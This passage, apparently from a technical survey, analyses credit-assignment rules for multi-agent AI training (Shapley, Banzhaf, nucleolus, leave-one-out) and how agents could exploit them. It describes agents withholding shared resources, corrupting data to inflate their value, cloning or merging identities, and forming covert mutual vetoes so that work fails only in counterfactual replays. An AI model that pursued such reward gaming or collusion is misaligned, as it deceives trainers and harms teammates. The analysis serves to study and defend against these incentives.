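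When a task has several steps, a baseline that the agent's current action cannot affect may still depend on its earlier actions. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common kind of baseline that keeps the recorded state fixed and averages over the actions the agent could take in that state. But the agent's earlier actions helped produce that state.

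Suppose agent 1 decides at step 1 whether to share the script, and the team earns 10 at step 2 either way. If agent 1 did nothing at step 2, the team would earn 4 with the script and 0 without it. The difference reward at step 2 is therefore 6 if agent 1 shared the script and 10 if it didn't. Training agent 1 to maximise the sum of these step-by-step differences will teach it to withhold the script.

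There are two ways to prevent this within a single run:

- **Subtract the baseline from the team's future return.** The trainer compares the total that the team goes on to earn with a baseline that depends only on events before the current action. At step 1, both choices lead to a return of 10 and have the same baseline, so neither earns more credit. The baseline at step 2 may depend on the choice at step 1, as long as it affects only the training of the action at step 2.
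- **Remove the agent from the start.** If the trainer replays the whole run with a fixed default policy in agent 1's place, the script is still available, so the baseline is 4 and agent 1's credit is 6 whatever it does.

If agent 1 moved the script in an earlier run, the replay must begin from an older copy of the files. The colleagues may also have changed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports experiments on mathematics problems in which some solving agents did better alone than with their partner. Such a partner has negative leave-one-out credit, which rises if the partner becomes helpful, but also if joint training leaves the solver unable to work alone.

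A trainer can compute the baseline using copies of the colleagues saved before they began working with the agent. The copies will become outdated, but this affects only the noise in leave-one-out credit, because the baseline must be independent of the agent but need not be accurate. Under the Shapley value, the agent could still gain through smaller coalitions that include it, as the idle worker did.

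A long-running system may have no suitable copy to return to, for example if the agent wrote much of the code that the other agents use. The trainer can still use the team's full result as the reward, but this no longer measures the agent's contribution.

*MAGIC* (2026) offers a way to detect some of these effects. It replaces one agent's action with alternatives, uses a learned model to predict what follows, and measures how much the teammates' future states differ. A large difference could help a trainer spot an action that restricts the others. But every prediction keeps the agent in the team, so the method may miss damage that appears only when the agent is absent, as when agent 1 keeps running the script on request.

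### Misreporting what coalitions are worth

An agent can also make coalitions look less capable than they are whenever the trainer relies on the agents for information about v. In an example from *Coalitional Games with Stochastic Characteristic Functions and Private Types* (2019), players report how long they need for various tasks, and their credit depends on these reports. One player raises its Shapley value from 47/192 to 67/192 by misreporting.

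*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in federated learning, where organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. Each organisation, or client, holds several blocks of data. Once the final model has been trained on all the blocks, a server measures their value by asking the clients to retrain the model on many subsets. A dishonest client can use better data than requested for some subsets and data it has corrupted for others. This doesn't change v(N), because the final model already exists.

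Each client's credit is a weighted sum of the worths of all the subsets. Under the Shapley value, a subset's weight is negative if the client owns a smaller share of the subset's blocks than of all the blocks. For example, a client with 4 of 12 blocks owns a third of the total. In a subset with one of its blocks and five from others, it owns only a sixth, so it gains credit by corrupting its block and making the subset look worse.

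Zheng and colleagues tested this data overvaluation attack in 90 runs with three clients, one of them dishonest. The attack raised the dishonest client's Shapley value by 106% to 210% on average, depending on how the data differed between clients. The other two clients together lost exactly what the dishonest client gained. Banzhaf values rose by 81% to 348%. Leave-one-out credit rose by more than 5,000% in every setting, partly because the values under honest reporting were close to zero. The attack also misled the server about which data to use. In one setting, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate after honest reports and 83.5% accurate after the attack.

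The proposed defence, Truth-Shapley, treats each client as one player, with either all of its blocks in a coalition or none of them. Every coalition that includes the client then has a positive weight in the client's credit, so the client has no reason to corrupt its data. A second calculation divides that credit among the client's blocks without changing the total. Zheng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is each client's best strategy under Truth-Shapley, and the attack gained nothing in their experiments.

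The proof assumes that each client believes its full, honest data would produce the best model in every coalition. A client that knew of better data could still use it in the retraining runs to exaggerate its own value. Truth-Shapley also doesn't prevent an agent from withholding a shared script, because it still subtracts the worth of coalitions that exclude the agent. For clients, this subtraction is safe only because they take no part in training those coalitions' models.

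*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) distinguishes this attack, in which identities stay fixed, from attacks that use false identities. But the attack depends on the trainer measuring parts of a participant separately, and the same can happen in a team of language models. Suppose one model plays two of three roles, and the trainer removes one role at a time to compute Shapley values. In the model's combined credit, the worth of each coalition containing one of its roles and the agent in the third role has a weight of −1/6. The model would therefore gain by doing poor work whenever its other role is missing, which it could easily notice from the missing messages. Removing both roles together would remove this incentive.

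## The nucleolus: protection against breakaway groups, and what it costs

Shapley credit can leave a group with less than it could earn alone. In the checker-and-workers game, the checker and the first worker get 5/6 between them, although they could earn 1 without the second worker. The nucleolus divides credit so that no group falls short or, if that is impossible, so that the largest shortfall is as small as possible. Under the nucleolus, however, an agent can lose credit by becoming more useful, or even because the team's result improves.

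### How to find the nucleolus

The excess of a coalition S, v(S) − x(S), measures its dissatisfaction with a division x, where x(S) is the total credit x gives its members. Two divisions are compared by listing the excesses of all coalitions except the empty one and the full team, from largest to smallest. At the first place where the lists differ, the division with the smaller entry is better. The nucleolus is the best division under this comparison.

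*The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) gives an example of a game with three players who earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 can earn 20 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 30, players 2 and 3 can earn 40, and all three can earn 42. The table shows the excesses under three ways of dividing the 42.

| Credits of players 1, 2, 3 | Players 1 and 2 | Players 1 and 3 | Players 2 and 3 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
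|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14 | −8 | 2 | 12 | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| 4, 24, 14 | −8 | 12 | 2 | −4 | −24 | −14 |
| 4, 14, 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −14 | −24 |

Equal division leaves players 2 and 3 with an excess of 12. Moving 10 from player 1 to player 2 gives players 1 and 3 an excess of 12 instead. The sorted list still starts with 12 and 2, but its third entry rises from −8 to −4, so this division is slightly worse. Moving 10 from player 1 to player 3 instead gives every pair an excess of 2. The three pairs' excesses always add up to 20 + 30 + 40 − 2 × 42 = 6, so any other division leaves at least one pair with an excess above 2. The nucleolus is therefore 4, 14, 24.

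In larger games, the standard method is a sequence of linear programs, which are optimisation problems whose goal and constraints are all linear. The first program finds the smallest number ε for which some division of v(N) satisfies

v(S) − x(S) ≤ ε for every coalition S except the empty one and the full team.

Some coalitions have an excess of exactly ε in every solution to the first program. The second program holds those excesses fixed and minimises the largest of the rest. Further programs repeat this step until only one division remains. Two different divisions can't both have the best list of excesses, because their average would have a better one.

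Suppose the three players can earn 72 together instead of 42. Player 1 has an excess of −x₁, and players 2 and 3 together have an excess of 40 − (72 − x₁) = x₁ − 32. The larger of these is smallest when x₁ = 16, which gives ε = −16. That leaves 56 for players 2 and 3, but the first program doesn't determine their split. In the second program, the excess of players 1 and 2 is 4 − x₂, and that of players 1 and 3 is x₂ − 42. These are equal when x₂ = 23, so the nucleolus is 16, 23, 33.

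A division is in the core exactly when no excess is positive, so this one is in the core. If any division meets that condition, the nucleolus does too, because it makes the largest excess as small as possible. When the total was 42, every division left some pair with a positive excess, so the core was empty. Iñarra and colleagues note that much of the literature calls this rule the prenucleolus and reserves "nucleolus" for a version in which no player gets less than it could earn alone.

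The first program has 2ⁿ − 2 constraints, so it needs the worth of every coalition, as the exact Shapley value does. Iñarra and colleagues report that at most 2(n − 1) coalitions determine the nucleolus, or 38 for twenty agents, but in general these coalitions are hard to find. Faster algorithms exist for games with a special structure, such as markets that match buyers with sellers.

Sampling also helps less than it does for the Shapley value. The Shapley value is an average, which a trainer can estimate from a random sample of coalitions, but the nucleolus depends on the most dissatisfied coalitions, which a sample may miss. Noisy measurements also make these coalitions hard to identify, because the ones that seem most dissatisfied tend to be those whose worth the trainer has overestimated. A team of ten has 1,022 coalitions to compare, and the largest of that many independent normal errors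 is typically more than three standard deviations.

### Breaking away without leaving

Economists usually interpret the core in terms of groups that could leave and keep what they earn. This applies directly to AI agents that choose their partners and whose groups keep the reward for their own tasks. Most agents in training cannot leave this way. If the checker and the first worker ignored the second worker, the trainer would still divide the reward among all three agents.

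But a group can get much the same result as leaving by making everyone else useless. If a group S does this without changing its own worth, v(S), the other agents become null players, and an efficient rule that gives null players zero will give S exactly v(S). A core division already gave S at least that much, so S gains nothing. Under the Shapley value, the checker and the first worker could raise their joint credit from 5/6 to 1 by disabling the second worker.

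This protects only the group's total. Under the nucleolus, the first worker still gains 1/2 by disabling its colleague, and the checker loses credit. The protection is therefore most useful when one learner collects the whole group's credits. Even then, the group may gain by making the others less useful but not useless, as agent 1 did by withholding the script.

The core also limits how much a group can get. Since the credits add up to v(N), giving every coalition at least its own worth means that no group T gets more than it adds to the rest of the team:

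x(T) ≤ v(N) − v(N∖T).

An idle worker that learns to duplicate a colleague's job therefore earns nothing, unlike under the Shapley value.

### Losing credit by improving

Young proved that with five or more players, no rule that always chooses from the core can be coalitionally monotonic. The proof compares two games, each with only one division in the core. In the first game, v(35) = 3, v(123) = 3, v(134) = 9, v(245) = 9, v(1245) = 9 and v(N) = 11, where v(35) is the worth of players 3 and 5 together. Any other coalition is worth as much as the most valuable of these coalitions inside it, or 0 if it contains none.

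Each player belongs to exactly three of the five smaller coalitions listed, so their credits add up to 3 × 11 = 33. The coalitions' worths also add up to 33. A core division must therefore give each coalition exactly its worth, and only one division does. In the second game, v(1245) and v(N) both rise to 12. Both sums are now 36, and again only one division is in the core.

| Game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Total |
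|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

Players 2 and 4 belong to both coalitions that improved, yet each loses 1. If v(N) is raised first and v(1245) second, the core stays non-empty throughout, so any core rule must reduce player 2's credit in at least one of the two steps. If player 2 could block the improvement, it would keep its credit of 1 and the team would earn 11 instead of 12. Under the Shapley value, players 1, 2, 4 and 5 would each gain 0.35 from the same change, and player 3 would lose 0.4.

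The impossibility also holds with four players, but *Core and monotonic allocation methods* found infinitely many coalitionally monotonic core rules for three players. In *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, Izquierdo and Rafels prove the four-player result with a family of games. In *Monotonic core solutions*, Arin (2010) uses a game from this family that is easy to recast as a team of agents.

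Suppose a team has two coders and two testers. A coder and a tester can finish one job, worth 12, so the full team can finish two jobs, worth 24. The four agents have symmetric roles in v, and both the nucleolus and the Shapley value give each of them 6. The first tester then learns to test both coders' work, so these three agents can earn 24 without the second tester.

In the core, the second tester now gets nothing because the team no longer needs it. But either coder could still earn 12 with the second tester, so each coder must get 12. That leaves nothing for the first tester, which lost all its credit by learning to do twice as much work. The Shapley value would raise its credit from 6 to 7.

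The same argument applies to every agent in the team, because each belongs to a three-agent coalition whose improvement would leave that agent with nothing. A coalitionally monotonic core rule therefore could not have given any agent positive credit before the improvement, but the credits had to add up to 24.

Izquierdo and Rafels quote the game theorist Michael Maschler, who concluded from Young's theorem that if monotonicity is essential because it provides incentives, "the nucleolus is not a solution concept that you should recommend". Izquierdo and Rafels show that the problem persists in the bargaining set, a larger set of divisions in which, whenever one player raises an objection against another, some group can answer it.

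### Losing credit when the team does better

The nucleolus also fails aggregate monotonicity, meaning that an agent's credit can fall when the team's total rises. This is worse for training because that agent then has a reason to prevent the team from doing better. In the earlier three-player example, though, all three credits rose when the total rose from 42 to 72.

In *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*, Britvin and Tarashnina recalculate a nine-player counterexample that Nimrod Megiddo published in 1974. When the team's worth rises from 12 to 13, player 6's credit falls from 2 to about 1.89, while every other player's credit rises.

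Twelve coalitions tie for the largest excess in this game, and the nucleolus reduces all twelve excesses equally by giving each coalition 1/3 more. Player 4 forms one of these coalitions with each of players 1, 2 and 3, so those three players must gain equal amounts. The three of them also form one of the twelve coalitions, so each gains 1/9. Player 4 must then gain 2/9 to bring each pair's gain to 1/3, and the same applies to player 5. Players 4, 5 and 6 form another of the twelve coalitions. Players 4 and 5 together gain 4/9, so player 6 must lose 1/9 to keep that coalition's gain at 1/3.

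Izquierdo and Rafels cite a proof by Toru Hokari that such failures occur with only four players, even in convex games, in which an agent never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Convex games always have a nonempty core, so the failures don't require an empty one.

*On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, a short 2010 article, describes examples of this failure as scarce and presents a four-player economic setting in which aggregate monotonicity is not an appealing requirement. Even if it is sometimes fair for an agent's credit to fall when the team's result improves, the drop is a bad training signal whenever the designer wants that improvement.

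One repair is to divide each excess by the number of agents in the coalition before comparing them. The resulting rule, the per-capita nucleolus, still chooses from the core when the core is not empty, and it satisfies aggregate monotonicity. It does not satisfy coalitional monotonicity, as no core rule can. In a six-player example by Arin, the full team earns 10, any five players that include player 1 earn 4, and every other coalition earns nothing. The rule gives 5 to player 1 and 1 to each of the others. If the worth of players 1 to 5 rises to 8 and the full team's rises to 12, player 1's credit falls to about 4.1.

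### Merging, splitting and cloning

Changing the number of players can help or hurt an agent under the nucleolus. With one checker and one worker, each gets 1/2. If the worker adds a clone of itself, the game becomes the two-worker game, where both workers get 0.

The same happens in any game that still has a non-empty core after the cloning. The team does equally well if either one of the clones is removed, so the limit on group credits caps each clone's credit at zero. If the core is empty, cloning can increase an agent's total credit. Suppose two agents can each do a whole task alone, so the nucleolus gives each of them half the credit. If one of them adds a clone of itself, the three interchangeable agents get 1/3 each, and the agent with the clone collects 2/3.

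In reverse, the checker-and-worker example shows that workers can gain by merging. The only core division gives the two separate workers 0 each, but if they merge, an anonymous rule must give the two remaining players 1/2 each. A rule is merging-proof if no group can gain by having the trainer count it as one player. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, use this game to prove that no anonymous core rule is merging-proof on all games with a non-empty core.

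They also prove that no such rule is splitting-proof, meaning that a player can sometimes gain by splitting into several identities. Suppose agents A and B can each earn 2 alone and 5 together. An anonymous rule gives each of them 2.5. A then splits into three identities. Any two of them can earn 2 together, while one alone earns nothing but can earn 3 with B. A core division must give each pair of identities at least 2, so the three together must get at least 3. B must get at least 2, so the only core division gives B 2 and each of A's identities 1, which raises A's total from 2.5 to 3.

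Agent A gains because the split creates three overlapping pairs, and any core allocation has to satisfy every pair. If the three identities were instead full clones, each able to do all of A's work, the core would be empty and the nucleolus would give them only 2 in total.

Knudsen and Østerdal get better results for convex games, where the Dutta-Ray solution is merging-proof. For these games, the solution chooses the most equal division in the core, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared credits.

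If every agent can also earn something alone, a splitting-proof core rule exists as well. It orders the agents by how much each adds to the rest of the team, from smallest to largest, and each agent gets what it adds when it joins in that order. If agents tie, the rule averages over their possible orders.

Knudsen and Østerdal give an example with four identical agents, where coalitions of one, two, three and four agents are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Every anonymous rule gives each agent 2.25. The table shows what happens when two agents merge.

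| Rule | Joint credit of the two agents | Credit after they merge |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| Nucleolus | 4.5 | 5 |
| Dutta-Ray solution | 4.5 | 3 |
| Splitting-proof core rule | 4.5 | 6 |

Under the Dutta-Ray solution, the merged agent would gain 1.5 by splitting again, and under the splitting-proof rule, separate agents gain 1.5 by merging. No anonymous rule can prevent both kinds of gain, even on convex games.

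The results for convex games also don't cover cloning. If two clones can each earn 2 alone but still earn only 2 together, the second adds less when the first is present, so the game is not convex. An agent that clones itself can therefore turn a convex game into one where these results no longer apply.

In a convex game, the nucleolus has few advantages over the alternatives. The Shapley value always lies in the core of such a game. The nucleolus is not coalitionally monotonic on convex games, whereas Hougaard, Keiding and Østerdal (2002), in *Monotonicity of Social Optima With Respect to Participation Constraints*, report that the Shapley value and the Dutta-Ray solution both are.

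### Training with nucleolus credit

In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained teams with a method based on the nucleolus so that agents would divide into small groups that handle different parts of a task. Each agent learns to predict the value of its own actions, and these predictions add up to the predicted value for the team. Another network estimates what each coalition could achieve, and the training objective includes the largest excess.

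This corresponds only to the first linear program, so it may not identify the nucleolus when that program has several solutions. The published formulas also add the largest excess to the objective and reduce its weight when the excess is positive, whereas a penalty on dissatisfied coalitions would do the opposite. This may be a misprint, but it makes it hard to tell how closely the trained agents' credits follow the nucleolus.

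The researchers compared their nucleolus method with four others. VDN adds up the agents' predictions, QMIX combines them with a monotonic network, OW-QMIX is a weighted version of QMIX, and SHAQ uses the Shapley value. In one environment, eight predators hunted four prey, and a capture required at least two predators. The nucleolus method learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final performance, catching the prey in about 25 turns.

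The other environment was a set of six combat maps from the video game StarCraft. The table gives approximate final win rates.

| Map | Nucleolus method | SHAQ | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | near 100% | 45% | near 100% (OW-QMIX) |
| 2c vs 64zg | near 100% | 90% | 90% (OW-QMIX) |
| 3s vs 5z | near 100% | at most 60% | near 100% (OW-QMIX and VDN) |
| 5m vs 6m | near 100% | 70% | near 100% (QMIX) |
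| 8m vs 9m | 80% | 20% | 50% (VDN) |
| Corridor | over 90% | at most 20% | 80% (VDN) |

The nucleolus method roughly matched or beat every other method on every map, with its clearest lead on 8m vs 9m. Its large advantage over SHAQ is weak evidence about the axioms, because VDN, which isn't based on a rule from cooperative game theory, also beat SHAQ on four of the six maps. The experiments didn't test the nucleolus method without the excess term, so the gains could come from other parts of the design.

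No team had more than eight agents, so there were at most 254 coalitions to compare. Li and colleagues leave to future work how much computation the nucleolus needs in larger teams. They also did not test strategic behaviour. The set of agents was fixed in advance, so none could merge, split or clone itself, and the researchers did not check whether agents withheld skills or weakened their teammates. A simple first test could use the coders and testers to see whether the first tester stops using its new skill once the skill begins to reduce its credit.

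## Merging: when several agents act as one

Under the nucleolus, two interchangeable workers together get no credit, but they get half if the trainer counts them as one agent. The problem is milder under the Shapley value, where merging raises their joint credit from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the team's output doesn't change.

### Ways of acting as one

A full merger replaces a group T with a single player. A coalition that includes this player is worth what it would have been worth with every member of T, and all other coalitions keep their old worth. No coalition can contain only part of the group, so the trainer no longer measures what the group's members can do separately.

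Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studies two agreements between players who both stay in the game, called proxy agreements and associations. Platz and Østerdal (2010), in *Forming and dissolving partnerships in cooperative game situations*, study a third, which they call a partnership and which amounts to a mutual veto. If v is the old game and w is the new one, the definitions for two players i and j are:

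- Proxy agreement: i acts for j. Then w(S) = v(S ∪ {j}) if S contains i, and w(S) = v(S∖{j}) otherwise.
- Association: either player brings in the other. Then w(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) if S contains i or j, and w(S) = v(S) otherwise.
- Mutual veto: neither player contributes without the other. Then w(S) = v(S) if S contains both, and w(S) = v(S∖{i, j}) otherwise.

A proxy agreement turns j into a null player. *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2018) points out that this null player is the only difference from a full merger. Its presence doesn't change the other players' credits under the Shapley value or the raw Banzhaf value, but it does under equal division, because the null player still receives a share.

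Suppose any four of five agents can finish a task worth 1. The table shows the total that agents A and B receive under each agreement.

| Agreement | Work available if only A is present | Work available if only B is present | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A's | B's | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full merger | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Proxy, A acts for B | both | neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
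| Association | both | both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mutual veto | neither | neither | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 |

The full team earns 1 in every row, so all the differences in credit come from coalitions that the trainer evaluates only for comparison. Leave-one-out credit is the easiest to exploit. Without an agreement, the team can lose any one agent and still earn 1, so everyone gets 0. With a mutual veto, removing A also removes B's work and leaves only three useful agents, so A and B get 1 each.

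This task is equivalent to a vote that needs four of five votes to pass, and the Shapley column matches Haller's results for voting. If every player has one vote, a proxy agreement never weakens the pair in a non-trivial majority game, but an association weakens it when the required majority is high enough. If players have different numbers of votes, a proxy agreement can also weaken the pair.

### Merging in a trained team

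None of these economists discusses AI agents, but each agreement has a plausible counterpart. A full merger happens when the trainer counts two roles as one player because the same model plays both, or when an orchestrator takes over a worker's job and no longer starts the worker. If the worker stays on the list of players but the orchestrator has all its tools and instructions, the result is closer to a proxy agreement. Two agents that can use each other's tools and notes form an association. Shared weights could have a similar effect if either copy can do the other's job in its absence.

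Two agents need only coordinate their policies to create a mutual veto. Each learns to produce nothing useful unless it sees a message from the other. In the real run both are present and work normally, so the trainer would notice the refusal only in replays that leave one of them out.

In the task above, A and B each start with a Shapley value of 0.2. If B starts withholding its work whenever A is absent, B's value falls to 0.15 and A's rises to 0.4. If A then does the same whenever B is absent, both values become 0.35. Each agent loses 0.05 by its own change, so separate learners have no reason to start, but a single model that plays both roles gains a combined 0.15 from each change.

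### When merging pays under the Shapley value

When three agents A, B and C are separate, C arrives between the other two in a third of the possible orders of arrival. If A and B merge, C can only arrive first or last. The merger therefore increases A and B's combined credit if C contributes more, on average, when it arrives between them than when it arrives first or last.

In the checker-and-workers game, the checker contributes 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives between the workers or last. If the workers merge, the checker can no longer arrive between them, so its average contribution falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the workers' combined share rises by 1/6.

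Merging can also reduce the agents' credit, as an example from Knudsen and Østerdal shows. Three agents are worth 1 each alone, 2 in any pair, and a together, where a is greater than 3. Two of them get a combined 2a/3 if they stay separate, but only (a + 1)/2 if they merge. For a = 9, merging reduces their credit from 6 to 5. In that case, the outsider contributes 1 if it arrives first or between the other two, but 7 if it arrives last, and the merger makes it arrive last more often.

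Substitutes and complements give a more general explanation. The complementarity of i and j when a coalition S is present is

I(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

This is positive if the two are complements in the presence of S and negative if they are substitutes. In a three-agent team with outsider k, the pair gains [I(∅) − I({k})]/6 by merging. The gain therefore depends on how the outsider changes their complementarity, not on whether they are complements to begin with. Segal proves more generally that merging is profitable when other players reduce the pair's complementarity and unprofitable when they increase it.

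The two workers are substitutes when the checker is present and neither substitutes nor complements when it is absent. The checker and the first worker are complements only when the second worker is absent. In both cases, the third agent makes the pair less complementary, so the pair gains 1/6 in credit by merging. If all three agents are necessary instead, any two add nothing without the third and are complements when it is present, so merging reduces their combined credit from 2/3 to 1/2.

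For a team of n agents, the gain is

Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / n! ] × (n − 2 − 2|S|) × I(S).

Complementarity between two agents counts for merging when fewer than half of the outsiders are present and against it when more than half are. In Knudsen and Østerdal's four-agent example, where coalitions of one to four agents are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9, two agents have a complementarity of 1 on their own, 1 with one outsider and 0 with both. The value with one outsider has no weight because exactly half the outsiders are present, so merging raises the pair's joint credit by (1 − 0)/6, from 4.5 to 4.67.

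Several groups can also merge at once. Knudsen and Østerdal report that Derks and Tijs (2000) studied the case where a whole team splits into groups that each act as one player, and found conditions under which a given group gains from merging under the Shapley value.

An orchestrator that collects its workers' credits as well as its own would have an incentive to follow the same pattern. It would absorb a worker that another could replace and keep its workers separate if the task needed all of them, regardless of which arrangement did the job better.

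### The raw Banzhaf value is neutral for pairs

In the table, no agreement changed the pair's raw Banzhaf value. To see why, take any coalition S of the other agents. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to four contributions by the pair: i joining S, i joining S and j, j joining S, and j joining S and i. In the sum of these contributions, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}) cancel out and leave

2 × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S) ].

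Under the Banzhaf value, two players who merge receive the same total as they would separately. For any coalition S of other players, each partner can join S either before or after the other. The partners' contributions in these cases add up to twice what the merged player would contribute to S. The merged game has one player fewer, so each contribution has twice the weight, and the total stays the same. The Shapley value lacks this property because it gives different weights to joining S and joining S with the partner already in it.

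Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) uses mergers to characterise the value. One of its axioms requires only that merging two players never lower their total credit. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, shows that this axiom and additivity together imply neutrality, meaning that merging leaves the total unchanged. Under an additive rule, each player's credit in the game −v is the negative of that player's credit in v. So if merging never lowers the pair's total in −v, it never raises their total in v.

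Casajus also proves that the raw Banzhaf value is the only rule that is neutral to full mergers of two players and satisfies the dummy axiom, which says that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets exactly that amount. A trainer who wants both properties must therefore use the raw Banzhaf value. Lehrer had also assumed symmetry, but it follows from the other axioms. *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus 2014) gives similar results for proxy agreements, associations and mutual vetoes with a fixed set of players.

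The protection does not extend to larger groups. Suppose a task worth 1 requires three agents. Each agent could join four coalitions of the others, counting the empty one, and adds value only to the coalition containing both. Each therefore has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/4, for a total of 3/4. If the first two merge, two players remain, with 1/2 each. The pair has gained nothing, but the third agent's credit has risen from 1/4 to 1/2. If the merged player then merges with the third agent, the resulting single player gets 1. Each merger was neutral for the two players involved, but the three agents together have gained 1/4 because the first merger raised the third agent's credit.

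A model that plays all the roles could gain much more from merging in a larger team. If a task needs all ten agents, their raw Banzhaf values total 10/512, or about 0.02, and they would get 1 if they merged. But if any two of three agents can do the task, each gets 1/2, and merging all three reduces their total from 1.5 to 1.

Casajus notes that the Shapley value has the opposite strength, because merging the whole team leaves the total unchanged, as it does under any efficient rule. Rescaling the Banzhaf value to make it efficient removes its neutrality for pairs. In the checker-and-workers game, the two workers have normalised Banzhaf values of 1/5 each, or 2/5 together, but would get 1/2 as one player.

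Outsiders can gain or lose from a merger under either rule. McQuillin and Sugden find that, for every semivalue, the effect on i when j merges with k equals the effect on j when i merges with k. Under the Shapley value, for example, the checker loses 1/6 when the workers merge, and a worker loses 1/6 when the checker merges with the other worker. McQuillin and Sugden interpret such losses as threats in bargaining.

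### Why efficiency, neutrality and the null-player axiom conflict

van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proves that no rule satisfies efficiency, collusion neutrality and the null-player axiom. The conflict already appears with three agents if any two of them can adopt a mutual veto.

Suppose a rule satisfies all three axioms. Consider a task worth 1 that needs agents 1 and 2. Agent 3 is null and gets 0. If agent 1 gets x, then by efficiency agent 2 gets the remaining 1 − x.

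If agents 1 and 3 now adopt a mutual veto, agent 1 no longer works without agent 3, so the task needs all three agents. Neutrality means that agents 1 and 3 still get x together, which leaves 1 − x for agent 2.

If agents 2 and 3 adopt the veto in the original task instead, the task again needs all three agents, so the game is the same as before. Neutrality now requires that agents 2 and 3 together get 1 − x. But agent 2 alone gets 1 − x in this game, so agent 3 must get 0.

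The same argument for a task that originally needs agents 1 and 3 shows that agent 2 gets 0 when all three are needed. Starting with agents 2 and 3 shows that agent 1 also gets 0. All three credits are therefore 0, but efficiency requires them to add up to 1.

A simple exploit adapts a related example that Platz and Østerdal use for symmetric rules. Agents A and B are both necessary, and a third agent only watches. An efficient and symmetric rule that gives null players zero must give A and B 1/2 each. If A makes its work depend on the watcher, for instance by giving the watcher a password that A then needs, all three agents become necessary and get 1/3 each. A model that plays both A and the watcher now gets 2/3 instead of 1/2, a gain of 1/6, although the watcher still does nothing useful.

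The problem is worse when agents' contributions are complements. Platz and Østerdal show that in convex games, under the Shapley value, no group can gain by dissolving a mutual veto, so forming one never lowers the group's total payoff.

### Fixed weights

One way to resolve the conflict is to give up the null-player axiom. *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* (van den Brink, 2009) shows that an efficient, collusion-neutral and linear rule must divide v(N) in proportion to weights that are the same for every game. If the rule is also symmetric, it must divide v(N) equally.

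With fixed weights, the credits don't depend on smaller coalitions, so agents gain nothing by manipulating them. But as with equal division, the credits also don't depend on who did the work.

Neutrality here also requires the list of agents to stay the same. If the trainer replaces two of three agents with one, equal division reduces the share that went to those two from 2/3 to 1/2. To prevent this, the new agent would need the sum of their weights.

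### Communication networks

The other solution is to restrict who can cooperate and who can collude. In *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*, van den Brink (2009) links every two players who can communicate, and only linked players can collude. A coalition can work together only if links inside it connect all its members. Otherwise it earns the sum of what its connected parts could earn.

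If the network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two players, some rules satisfy all three axioms. One kind, the hierarchical outcome, chooses a player as the root. Each player then gets the worth of the branch that starts with it, minus the worths of the smaller branches directly below it. The average tree solution averages these payoffs over all possible roots.

Suppose an orchestrator has three workers that communicate only with it. Each worker adds 1 when the orchestrator is present and nothing otherwise, so the team earns 3. The last three columns show the joint credit of the orchestrator and one worker.

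| Rule | Orchestrator | Each worker | No agreement | Mutual veto | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Hierarchical outcome, orchestrator as root | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average tree solution | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.33 |

Both tree rules are neutral to the veto, but they give the workers less reward than the Shapley value does. When the orchestrator is the root, each worker gets only what it could earn alone. That is zero here, however well the worker performs, so the workers get no training signal. The average tree solution gives each worker a quarter of what it adds. It is not neutral to a full merger, because removing a player also removes a possible root and changes the average.

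This literature does not address whether a real orchestrator and its workers form such a network, and they seem to do so only under fairly strict conditions. If two workers can also exchange messages or edit the same files, they form a cycle with the orchestrator. *Hierarchical outcomes and collusion neutrality on networks* (Park and Ju, 2016) proves that the three axioms are compatible on network games only if the network is a tree. *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) proves that a cycle also makes them incompatible when collusion takes the form of associations. Workers that share weights might coordinate without a link, because each can predict what the other will do.

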